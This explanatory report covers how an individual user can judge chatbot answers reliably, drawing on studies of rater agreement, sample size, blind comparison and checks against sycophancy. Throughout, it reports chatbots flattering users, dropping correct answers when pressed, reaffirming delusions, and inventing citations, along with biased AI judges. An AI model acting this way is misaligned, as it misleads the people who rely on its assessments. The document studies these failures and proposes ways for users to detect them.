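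Two people can disagree often without holding opposite views. In *Distill, Debate, Discover* (2026), two people comparing research ideas gave the same verdict only 44% of the time, but they contradicted each other in just 10% of cases. Much of the disagreement came from one person seeing a tie where the other saw a winner. A manager and a colleague who disagree in this way may not need to resolve the difference.

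### When more examples don't help

Raters can differ enough to decide which chatbot wins. In *Two Emojis of Difference*, Sadab and Sakhawat (2026) re-examined their own comparison of eight language models, each of which had summarized 290 Bangla sentences in emojis. Three fluent speakers rated every summary, giving 6,960 ratings. A standard analysis, which accounted only for the choice of sentences, found significant differences in 19 of the 28 pairs of models. When Sadab and Sakhawat also treated the three raters as a sample of possible raters, none of the 28 differences was significant.

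Removing one rater changed which model came first in two cases out of three. Claude 3 Haiku ranged from first place to last, depending on which raters were left.

Sadab and Sakhawat used the following measure of how reliable the models' average scores were:

G = V(model) / [V(model) + V(model × rater)/R + V(model × sentence)/S + V(rest)/(R × S)]

V is variance, R is the number of raters and S is the number of sentences. V(model × rater) is large when different people favour different models. It is divided only by R, so adding sentences cannot reduce it. Three raters would not have brought G up to 0.8 even with 500,000 sentences, but 27 raters would have been enough with the original 290.

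This example is extreme because the three raters agreed only slightly more often than they would have by chance, and emojis leave a lot of room for taste. But the same formula applies to a manager who tries two chatbots on a thousand requests. She can become very sure which one she prefers without learning much about which her colleagues would prefer.

### Why nine people agreed almost perfectly

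People can agree very closely on some tasks. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (Tiwari, September 2026), nine people scored 300 answers from 0 to 100. The average correlation between two people's scores was 0.967, and the lowest for any pair was 0.939.

Tiwari does not explain this unusually high agreement, but it probably arose largely because the answers varied so much in quality. They came from a version of GPT-2 with 124 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards, so some were probably acceptable and others plainly wrong. A wide range of quality raises reliability even if the raters are no more careful. If each person's scores are off by about 5 points and the true quality of the answers has a standard deviation of 27 points, reliability is 27²/(27² + 5²), or 0.97. If the answers are all about equally good, with a standard deviation of 3.3 points, the same errors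 give a reliability of 0.30. Someone comparing two leading chatbots in late 2026 is usually closer to the second case.

The answers were also short, with a median of 77 characters, so everyone could take in the whole text. With a long memo, two readers may notice different paragraphs. Many of Tiwari's questions concerned facts or mathematics, which often have a right answer. But a fifth were writing tasks, where one would expect tastes to differ, so the high agreement is still somewhat surprising.

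People also tend to agree more about features they can point to. Qiu and colleagues' participants agreed much more about similarity of form, such as lists and headings (alpha of 0.61), than about similarity of meaning (0.33). So the manager and a colleague would probably agree on whether her memo has a clear structure, but less on whether it takes the weaknesses of her plan seriously.

Describing what each score means can help too. Zouhar and colleagues gave translators clearer guidelines, a tutorial and a scale in steps of five, with a description for each range. A score from 45 to 60 meant that the main ideas came across but the text needed substantial revision. The average difference between two translators fell from 15.9 to 13.4 points, while the difference between two scores by the same translator hardly changed, from 5.9 to 5.5. The changes seem mainly to have brought people's standards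 closer together. Zouhar and colleagues made them all at once, so they can't say which worked.

### Another set of prompts

Suppose the manager gives the same ten requests to two chatbots and prefers the first chatbot's answer seven times. The 95% confidence interval for how often she would prefer it is wide, from about 35% to 93%. If her true rate were 35%, she would still pick it seven or more times in about one set in 40, and seven or fewer picks would be about as rare if her true rate were 93%. If she had no preference and chose by coin flip, she would pick the first chatbot at least seven times in 17% of sets.

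One chatbot has to win nine of ten comparisons, or 33 of 50, before chance becomes an unlikely explanation by the usual standard. If the manager preferred the first chatbot in 35 of 50 comparisons, again 70%, the interval would narrow to roughly 55% to 82%.

Her inconsistency makes the true difference between the chatbots harder to see. Suppose she usually prefers the first chatbot on every request, but goes against that preference one time in five, as in the repeat test. The first chatbot would then win only eight comparisons out of ten on average. If she usually preferred it on 70% of requests, it would win 62% on average (0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2).

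The interval also assumes that the ten requests are a fair sample of what she will ask for later. If they were all for memos, they would be weak evidence of how well the chatbot handles spreadsheets. Schools have the same problem when they assess writing, because a student may do well on one topic and badly on the next. *Exploring LLM Autoscoring Reliability in Large-Scale Writing Assessments Using Generalizability Theory* (2025) found that with a single human rater, students had to write on at least four prompts for each type of task for their scores to reach the target reliability.

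A chatbot can also give different answers to the same request, though this may matter less than it used to. Qiu and colleagues compared models released between 2024 and 2026 on 25 measures of similarity, such as wording and layout. On 17 of the 22 measures that changed significantly, a model's answers to the same question had become more alike. Answers that look alike can still differ in whether a citation is real.

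If the manager asks a chatbot to pick the better of two answers, the verdict can also change from one run to the next. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) asked two small OpenAI models to compare 29 pairs of answers 50 times each. On average, 13.6% of the verdicts went against the model's own majority for that pair. It took 11 repeats for the majority verdict to have a 95% chance of matching the majority of all 50. The answers in each pair were deliberately close in quality, so verdicts would probably change less often if one answer were clearly better. Yagubyan also varied which answer came first, and one model favoured the first answer, so some of the changes came from the order rather than from randomness.

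Repeating a prompt can make the result look more certain than it is. Kishore (2026), in *How many prompts, models, and runs?*, used language models to score how appropriately language learners phrased their answers. Repeated runs of one set-up agreed closely, with an alpha of 0.91 to 0.94. But the reliability of a single set-up was only 0.74 once Kishore counted the choice of prompt and model as sources of error.

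### The case for vibe-testing

A single user's verdict has looked weak so far, but an average over many users also has a serious weakness, because it can hide differences in what people need. In *From Feelings to Metrics*, Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues (2026) give this as a reason to vibe-test models on one's own prompts.

Itzhak and colleagues surveyed 51 volunteers, nearly all of them AI specialists or other technical users. 82% had vibe-tested models, and 86% had encountered a model that felt very different from what its benchmark scores suggested. Most often they tried tasks from their own work and compared answers side by side. When asked what they looked for, 92% chose correctness, 59% clarity and 41% how well the answer fitted their way of working. The researchers also analysed 40 public comparisons of models from blogs, forums, articles and videos. They concluded that people adapt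 both their prompts and their criteria.

They then tested whether these adaptations could change which model wins. They described four imaginary users, from a beginner to an advanced developer, and took 100 programming problems from a standard test. A language model rewrote each problem the way each user might have phrased it. Other language models compared the answers from that user's point of view, but a correct program always beat an incorrect one. The table shows how often GPT-5.1 beat the older GPT-4o.

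| Imaginary user | Original prompts | Reworded, but not for the user | Rewritten for the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beginner | 9% | 8% | 94% |
| Intermediate learner | 16% | 19% | 77% |
| AI researcher | 63% | 70% | 97% |
| Advanced developer | 88% | 95% | 82% |

On the original prompts, the answers were the same for everyone, but GPT-5.1 won 88% of the time by the developer's criteria and 9% by the beginner's, a difference due to the criteria alone. Personalised prompts reversed the result for the beginner and the intermediate learner. Ordinary rewording did not, so the reversal came from what the new prompts said about the user.

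One possible reason is that GPT-5.1 can explain more when the prompt makes clear that a beginner is asking. Itzhak and colleagues noticed that it often gave brief answers focused on the solution, which is not what a beginner wants. A standard test that leaves out the user's experience level measures how the model answers without that information.

Language models stood in for real users in these comparisons. GPT-5.1 also rewrote the prompts and was one of three judges of its own answers, so it may have favoured itself. The results were mostly similar when a Qwen model rewrote the prompts, so this bias is less likely to explain the whole effect. Six graduate students checked a small sample of the verdicts. They agreed with the language models 89% of the time on the original prompts, but agreement was low on the personalised prompts, on which the reversal depends, and that check was inconclusive.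 The effect was also much weaker for two Qwen models, and all the tasks were about programming.

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, in which people judged answers to their own questions, offers better evidence that users are hard to replace. A language model given the same personal details predicted their strong preferences only 59.6% of the time, while a model trained on users' choices reached 72.8%. People repeated 74% of their strong preferences three days later, so there may be little room to improve on the trained model. However, the 72.8% and 74% figures come from different sets of comparisons, and the repeat test was small.

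### What one user can establish

Inconsistency in the manager's own verdicts undermines her claim that a memo suits her, though low agreement between people does not. A preference that lasts only a few days is a poor reason to pay for a year's subscription.

She can also find out by herself which chatbot suits her work, but she needs more than one memo. She has to compare them on enough requests to rule out luck, and those requests have to resemble the work she does. If she can barely detect a difference after 50 comparisons, it is unlikely to matter much to her, so it may not be worth settling which is better.

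Once she recommends the chatbot to the whole company, she is making a claim about other people, and testing it more herself won't support that claim. How many people she should ask depends on how much they disagree. If a single rating has a reliability of 0.30, ten people give a reasonably stable average. For impressions such as how human a chatbot seems, she might need 30. If different jobs call for different chatbots, a single average could mislead her, and she would do better to ask the sales staff and the accountants separately.

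One person can verify some factual claims, however reliable people's opinions are. If the manager looks up a citation and establishes that the study does not exist, she has shown that the chatbot can invent sources, whether or not anyone shares her impression of the memo. To estimate how often it does this, she would have to check many citations from different requests, but how many people liked the memo would still be irrelevant.

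### Consistent and wrong

Low reliability limits how accurate a judgement can be. In the standard theory of measurement, the correlation between a rating and what it is supposed to measure cannot exceed the square root of the rating's reliability. At a reliability of 0.30, the limit is about 0.55. Even a perfectly reliable rating can have zero correlation with what it is supposed to measure.

In Tiwari's experiment, Llama 3 8B, a small language model, scored each of the 300 answers three times and gave the same score every time for 97.3% of them. But its scores had a correlation of only 0.275 with the nine people's average scores, and were 23 points too high on average. A Qwen model gave the same score every time for fewer answers, 92.3%, but its scores were closer to the people's.

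A person's ratings can also be consistent but biased. One of Sadab and Sakhawat's three raters ranked the models almost exactly by how many emojis they produced. The language models that rated answers in Kishore's study gave higher scores to longer ones, and none of the measures of reliability or agreement revealed this. Averaging over more raters doesn't remove a bias they all share.

Ghafouri and colleagues warn that consistency checks cannot catch someone who always misreads a criterion in the same way. A person who takes "helpful" to mean "informative" will give much the same ratings each time, and may be sincere.

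Suppose a colleague who knows the field spots memos with invented studies 80% of the time, and which memos she misses varies from day to day. If she reads the same fabricated memo on two different days, her verdicts will match only 68% of the time. The manager, who counts the citations, will reach the same wrong verdict every time.

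## What makes one person's evaluation more accurate

The manager could guard against a wrong verdict by learning more about chatbots, changing what she types, or changing how she checks the answer. Researchers have tested warnings on real users, but they have tested new wordings mostly with scripted prompts or simulated users. The case for many of the checks rests on reasoning and arithmetic rather than experiments.

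### Warning labels

Warning labels are meant to stop people from mistaking a flattering chatbot for an impartial one. Legislators have proposed them, especially to protect minors. Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues tested three labels on 2,610 people in *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (June 2026).

Each participant spent eight turns talking to a version of GPT-4o about a real quarrel. The model was instructed to treat the participant's behaviour as reasonable and justified. One group saw no label, and the other three saw a banner above the chat throughout. The basic banner read "This chatbot is AI, not human." The flattery warning was that the chatbot "may agree with and validate you even when you are wrong." The harm warning added that this has negative effects on people's relationships and well-being.

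Participants then rated the chatbot and how far they had been in the right. They also rated whether they should apologise, do something to make things better or change something about themselves. The table compares each labelled group with the unlabelled one using d, the difference between the two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation. The last two rows include 95% confidence intervals.

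| | Basic banner | Flattery warning | Harm warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in the chatbot's morals | No significant change | −0.18 | −0.16 |
| Trust in its performance | No significant change | −0.11 | −0.11 |
| How objective it seemed | No significant change | −0.11 | −0.11 |
| Likelihood of using it again | No significant change | −0.15 | −0.11 |
| Quality of its replies | No significant change | No significant change | −0.14 |
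| Belief in having been right | −0.05 (−0.15 to +0.06) | −0.08 (−0.19 to +0.03) | −0.09 (−0.20 to +0.02) |
| Willingness to repair the quarrel | +0.03 (−0.08 to +0.14) | +0.06 (−0.05 to +0.17) | −0.01 (−0.12 to +0.09) |

Even the largest effect, d = −0.18, is small. If we randomly picked one person who saw the warning and one who did not, the person who saw it would trust the chatbot less about 55% of the time, compared with 50% if the warning had no effect.

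Ibrahim and colleagues conclude that warnings change what people think of a chatbot but not how much it influences them. The evidence that its influence stays the same is weaker than the paper's title suggests. The two stronger warnings lowered people's belief that they had been right by 0.08 and 0.09, nearly as much as they lowered the chatbot's perceived objectivity (0.11), but only the change in objectivity was statistically significant. The estimated effects on repairing the quarrel are close to zero, which fits the conclusion better.

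The researchers decided in advance that an effect below 0.15 would be too small to matter. By that standard, only two of the six intervals in the last two rows clearly rule out a useful effect, and both concern repairing the quarrel. The study also had no group with a chatbot that didn't flatter, so it couldn't measure how much of flattery's influence remained despite the labels.

A banner warning users about flattery is unlikely to help much. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that flattery may work by making people feel understood, and the warnings did not reduce that feeling. People may also accept that chatbots flatter users but doubt that this applies to them. Chandra and colleagues' simulated users benefited from knowing about flattery, but they re-estimated how often the chatbot was flattering them after every reply, which real people don't do while reading a memo.

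A general warning also doesn't identify which sentence the manager should check. An interface that required her to open the third citation before scoring the memo might work better because it would give her a specific task. The label study did not test this kind of interface.

### Asking instead of telling

Changing the request targets the chatbot's sycophancy rather than the user's opinion of the chatbot. In *Ask Don't Tell*, Dubois, Ududec and colleagues (2026) tested whether a chatbot flatters users less when they ask a question than when they make a claim. The researchers work at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models.

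The study used 40 yes-or-no questions on debatable matters, such as whether al dente pasta is preferable to soft pasta. A language model turned each question into ten claims, some stated plainly and others starting with phrases like "I believe" or "I am convinced". GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered each of the 440 prompts ten times. Two of those models scored the answers from 0 to 15 for flattery, excessive agreement and similar faults.

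Answers to questions scored close to zero for sycophancy. Answers to claims scored 24 percentage points higher, and the scores rose as the user sounded more certain. The researchers then tried three ways of reducing sycophancy in answers to claims. The table gives their statistical model's estimates as changes in the odds that an answer scores above any given level.

| Remedy | Change in the odds |
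|---|---|
| Tell the chatbot to answer "without being sycophantic" | −46% |
| Tell the chatbot to restate the claim as a question, then answer it | −62% |
| Have another model restate the claim, and pass on only the question | −81% |

The last remedy probably did best because it was the only one of the three that kept the user's belief out of the answering model's input.

These results come from single prompts that a model wrote and models scored, with no real users. The chatbots agreed less, but the questions had no clear answers, so the study does not show that they were right more often. It also did not test whether people judge a less agreeable answer more accurately.

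Adding a question mark is not enough if the user has already stated her view. In *This Is a Good Paper, Right?*, Parikh (2026) gave 106 models, including several of the newest, 20 everyday decisions and required them to answer yes or no. Parikh presented each option in a decision as the user's choice in turn, so the models' own preferences cancelled out. The table shows how often the models said yes, on average.

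| Form of the question | Neutral | Ending in "right?" | Ending in "maybe?" |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Is Luna the better choice?" | 48% | 41% | 68% |
| The same, after naming both options | 31% | 29% | 59% |
| "Should I go with Luna?" | 71% | 54% | 75% |

When the user first said "I've settled on Luna" and then asked whether it was the better choice, agreement rose by 24 points on average compared with the neutral question. It rose in 105 of the 106 models.

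Many recent models agreed less when the user asked for confirmation with "right?". Claude Fable 5 said yes to 51% of the neutral questions in the first row, compared with 19% with "right?" and 65% with "maybe?". Parikh warns against reading this as good judgement, because the same models agreed more with a user who sounded unsure or stated a preference. A user who wrote "right?" to get a tougher answer would be relying on a quirk that could disappear with the next version.

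In the neutral column, "Should I go with Luna?" got a yes 71% of the time. A model that always picked exactly one of two options would say yes half the time, so the models must often have approved both. If the manager asks "Should we move to a four-day week?", a yes may only mean that the plan is acceptable, and the chatbot might also have said yes to keeping five days. She would do better to name both options and ask for a comparison.

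Parikh's decisions had no right answers, and a forced "no" could mean disagreement or a refusal to choose. But user opinions seem to matter in other tests too. *Claim Framing as a Driver of LLM Sycophancy* (2026) reports that user opinions influenced all 14 models tested on 42,000 questions, whatever the model's size, and made the models more confident on difficult questions. Some of the "high" labels in the manager's memo could therefore reflect her own enthusiasm.

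### Telling the chatbot not to agree

An instruction such as "don't just agree with me" is easy to add and reduced sycophancy in Dubois and colleagues' experiment, though by less than restating the claim did. A stronger instruction in Naveed and Fain's study was much better at countering the influence of a user's praise than that of her dislike.

The effect may also fade during a long conversation. Luthra (2026), in *Models Can Critique Delusions in Isolation but Revert to Affirming Them*, had simulated users discuss delusional beliefs with several models. The models disagreed openly when told to be honest or told that their replies had made the user more confident. But they went back to agreeing within a few turns once the simulated user returned to the subject. Luthra ran most of these tests on one small model, Claude Haiku 5.5, and published them as a forum post, so the evidence is preliminary.

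Training a model not to give in to users can also make it too resistant to correction. *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (2026) argues that such training should preserve the model's ability to revise its answers for good reasons. A chatbot that rejects every correction is no more useful to the manager than one that accepts them all. If she tells it that her company already has a weekend phone team, its assessment of the plan should change.

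### A new session that doesn't know whose plan it is

Luthra also gave the models the same delusional claims outside the conversation, and the models criticised them correctly, so they were evidently able to identify the errors. Luthra suspects that a model's earlier approving replies lead it to keep approving, but has not tested this.

A new session removes those replies only if the chatbot doesn't carry information over between sessions. TWiT.tv reports that when Mikah Sargent tested GPT-6, he ran each test in its own temporary chat with personalisation turned off, which excluded saved memories and custom instructions. The manager would need similar settings, because information saved from last week's conversation may show that the plan is hers.

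She should also leave herself out of the request. When Dubois and colleagues replaced "I believe" with "the user believes", the odds of a higher sycophancy score fell by only about 21%. But the model could still tell that the claim came from the person it was answering, so this was a poor test of hiding whose claim it was. *Affective Context Amplifies Sycophancy in LLM Responses* (2026) went further to get a model's independent opinion of what someone had done. It presented the person as an unspecified third party, asked five times in different words and took the majority verdict. The researchers then sent the same post as an ordinary message from the user to see how the reply differed. The manager can copy this method by describing "a company" that is considering the change.

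If the manager has already revealed her view, she can open another session and claim the opposite one. In *I Told ChatGPT I Was a Scientist*, Illingworth (2026) describes asking an AI tool for feedback on a poem. The tool praises the poem, then agrees that it is trash when told so. When a verdict reverses like this, neither version is worth much. The reasons may still be useful, because an objection to the four-day week can be correct even if the chatbot raised it only because she said she disliked the plan. She should therefore check the objections from that session but ignore its conclusion.

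### Blind comparison and the AI placebo effect

The remedies described so far change what the chatbot writes, so they don't help a user who has already decided that one chatbot is better than another, and whose ratings may simply reflect that expectation. A related problem is the AI placebo effect, in which people expect to do better, or think they have, because they believe an AI is helping them, even if it isn't.

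Hiding the names should remove the influence of a chatbot's reputation. A calculation shows why even a slight bias matters. Suppose two chatbots are equally good, and the manager's scores for their answers vary randomly with a standard deviation of one point. Without realising it, she adds half a point for her favourite. Then

P(she prefers her favourite) = Φ(0.5 / √2) ≈ 0.64

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Her favourite would win about 32 of 50 comparisons, just short of the 33 that would make chance an unlikely explanation. With 200 comparisons it would win about 128, which looks like overwhelming evidence. Collecting more comparisons makes her more certain of a difference that doesn't exist.

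A user could compare two chatbots blind by asking a colleague to paste their answers into plain documents, toss a coin to decide which is A, and keep the key until the user has written down her scores. This might take the colleague 20 minutes for ten pairs. It works less well if the user recognises a chatbot by its style.

Readers who don't know who wrote a text may also try to guess. In *LLM or Human?* (2026), people who did not know whether a person or a language model had written a research summary searched it for signs of AI. Those who knew paid more attention to the content and, for instance, asked for more specific details. The colleague can avoid this distraction by telling readers that chatbots wrote both answers and hiding only which chatbot wrote each one.

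Blinding doesn't help an evaluator who applies a bad standard. The evaluators in *Plausibility as Failure* worked blind and still missed the contradiction about the UNESCO charter. The manager also knows when she is using a chatbot, so the placebo effect can still distort her sense of how much it helps. If she has many similar tasks, she can toss a coin to decide which ones to do with the chatbot and time them all, as METR did with programmers.

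### A standard written before the answer

One kind of criteria drift occurs when people fit their standard to what they have read. Writing down the criteria and a failing score before reading an answer is meant to prevent this. The manager might write, "If any study does not exist, the memo fails." If she then finds that one of the five studies does not exist, she can't easily decide that four out of five is good enough.

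This argument rests on reasoning, but the warning-label study shows how such a rule works. Ibrahim and colleagues used a figure of 0.15 to define in advance what would count as evidence of no useful effect, so readers can see that most of their results did not meet that standard. Without it, readers could easily mistake "not significant" for "no effect".

A fixed standard can also be wrong, and reading an answer sometimes brings a real requirement to mind, as it did for the dietitian who saw the paleo diet. The manager can allow for both by adding criteria at any time but waiting until the next memo to relax any that seem too strict.

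### Planted errors and known answers

Planted errors measure something the manager otherwise can't see, which is how many mistakes she misses. A colleague changes a few facts in a text without telling her where, and she reviews it as usual. If there were s planted errors and she found k of them, along with n genuine ones, then

estimated number of genuine errors = n × s / k

Suppose a colleague plants five errors in a chatbot's answer, and the user checking it finds two of them and three genuine errors. If she found the same share of both kinds, the answer contains about 3 × 5/2, or 7.5, genuine errors, so she has probably missed four or five. The estimate is rough because the numbers are so small. It will also be too low if the planted errors are easier to spot than the genuine ones, as a swapped date is easier to notice than a missing objection. The colleague must keep a list of the planted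 errors and remove them after the check.

A user can test the chatbot in a similar way, by asking about something she already knows. In 27 conversations, Illingworth made three false claims about climate change to ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, pressing them with plain disagreement, a pretence of expertise or made-up evidence. Only ChatGPT gave way, and it stopped correcting the false claims after Illingworth posed as a scientist. The test followed a report by UNESCO and University College London in which all 15 models gave up a significant share of their correct answers on climate, usually at the first objection.

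Nine conversations per chatbot can expose a serious weakness but cannot rule one out. A chatbot that gives way in a quarter of conversations would still pass all nine about 8% of the time.

The manager would learn more from a test closer to her own work. Suppose her company once tried a rota that failed because nobody covered the phones at lunchtime. She could describe that rota as a new proposal and see whether the chatbot finds the problem. If it doesn't, she has little reason to be reassured that it didn't mention the fifth day. The test takes perhaps ten minutes. She should repeat it when the chatbot changes, because the earlier result may no longer apply.

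### Repeated runs, opened sources and a second reader

Asking the same question again in a new session can reveal errors that vary from one answer to the next. Some models' answers change even within one conversation. *AI chatbots can flip-flop on false claims when users keep repeating them* (Hedrih, 2026) describes a study that repeatedly gave seven models the same false statement. The models affirmed it in 0.08% to 12.3% of their responses, and some switched unpredictably between accepting and rejecting it, so a user who stopped after one reply could have seen either answer.

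If she asked for a yes-or-no judgement, she can reasonably take the majority answer. If she asked for a list of objections, she should keep every objection and judge each on its merits, because a majority vote would discard the rare ones she most needs. Suppose the chatbot raises the problem of fifth-day customers in 30% of its answers. A single answer would miss it 70% of the time. With five answers, there is an 83% chance that at least one will mention it, but only a 16% chance that most of them will. Repetition won't help if the chatbot never raises the problem.

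Opening the cited sources checks directly for fabrication, and rereading the memo can't replace it. Three of the manager's five studies don't exist, so opening one at random would give her a 60% chance of finding an invented study, and opening two would give her a 90% chance. But if only one of the five were invented, opening two would catch it 40% of the time. She should open all five, since a single invented study is enough to embarrass her in front of the board.

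A user checking a chatbot's citation should open the study itself instead of searching for the claim, and read enough to see whether it supports the sentence that cites it. For example, a chatbot may support a claim about office productivity by citing a real study of nurses' sleep that shows nothing about office work.

A second reader is most useful for noticing what the memo leaves out. Suppose the manager has a 20% chance of noticing the missing customers and a colleague has a 60% chance. If their chances are independent, there is a 68% chance that at least one of them will notice. The gain will be smaller if the colleague shares the manager's background and enthusiasm for the plan, because the colleague will tend to miss the same things. The head of customer service is therefore a better choice than another supporter of the plan. Until the colleague has finished, the manager should not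 mention her own score or reveal whose plan it is.

### The four-day-week memo again

The manager can combine these remedies into a procedure for her memo. Before she writes the request, she asks the head of customer service and one other person each for their biggest worry about a four-day week. She writes down both answers but leaves them out of the request, so she can compare them with the weaknesses the memo lists.

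She then opens a temporary session and types something like: "A company of 60 people answers customer calls from Monday to Friday. Compare keeping its five-day week with moving to a four-day week on the same pay. Link to every study you use." She leaves out whose idea the four-day week is and which option she prefers. She mentions the calls because it would be unfair to fail a memo for overlooking information the chatbot wasn't given.

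The table shows how her five criteria change. The times are rough estimates.

| Original item | Replacement | The memo fails if | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoid flattery | Leave her own view out of the request | Not scored | 2 minutes |
| Cite at least five studies | Every study exists and supports the sentence that cites it | One study does not exist, or one that the argument depends on does not support it | 25 minutes |
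| Name the plan's weaknesses | The memo raises both of the worries she collected | It leaves one out | 15 minutes, mostly talking to colleagues |
| Use a clear structure | The same, as a matter of taste | Never for this alone | 1 minute |
| Give a confidence level for each claim | Check the three most important "high" claims outside the chatbot | One is wrong | 15 minutes |

She should open the sources first, because one invented study is enough to reject a memo. Three of the original memo's five studies were invented, so she would have found one after opening 1.5 sources on average, which takes less than ten minutes. She would have rejected the memo before reading its section on weaknesses.

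If the memo passes, she opens another session, describes the two options again without the memo, and asks for the most likely reasons the change could fail. She does this three times and adds any new objections to her list. This takes about ten minutes. She doesn't ask whether the memo follows her instructions, since she would learn little from a yes. Finally, a colleague spends 15 minutes reading the memo without seeing her score.

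If the memo fails because it left out the customers, she can ask the chatbot to add them, but she would need a new objection from someone else to test the revised memo.

Nobody has tested this procedure as a whole. The evidence for leaving her opinion out is fairly good, though it comes only from experiments on chatbots. Looking up the studies doesn't need an experiment to justify it. The case for collecting objections beforehand, pooling repeated runs and deciding what score counts as failing rests on reasoning rather than experiments.

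### When a quick impression is enough

The full procedure takes the manager a little over an hour, which would be absurd for a birthday message. A check is worth making if

p × d × L > c

where p is the chance of a serious error, d is the chance that the check will catch it, L is what the error would cost and c is the cost of checking. Suppose there is a one in six chance that the memo contains invented sources, the check catches them 80% of the time, and a bad memo would waste 40 hours of the company's time. The check then saves 5.3 hours on average for an hour's work. If the worst outcome were 15 minutes of lost time, the same check would save about two minutes.

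A quick personal impression is enough when the user is the authority on the question, as with the tone of an email to her own team. It is also enough when a mistake would do little harm and she would soon notice it, as when a recipe calls for an ingredient she doesn't have or a formula gives an obviously wrong total in a small spreadsheet. She can also stop there if the impression is bad, because she doesn't need to check the citations in a memo she has already decided not to use.

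Many tasks matter more than a birthday message but less than a board paper. For those, she can check just the claim that would do the most damage if wrong. In a two-page summary of a supplier's contract, that might be the notice period. Finding the clause takes three minutes, and she learns more from it than from asking the chatbot for a second opinion on the whole summary.
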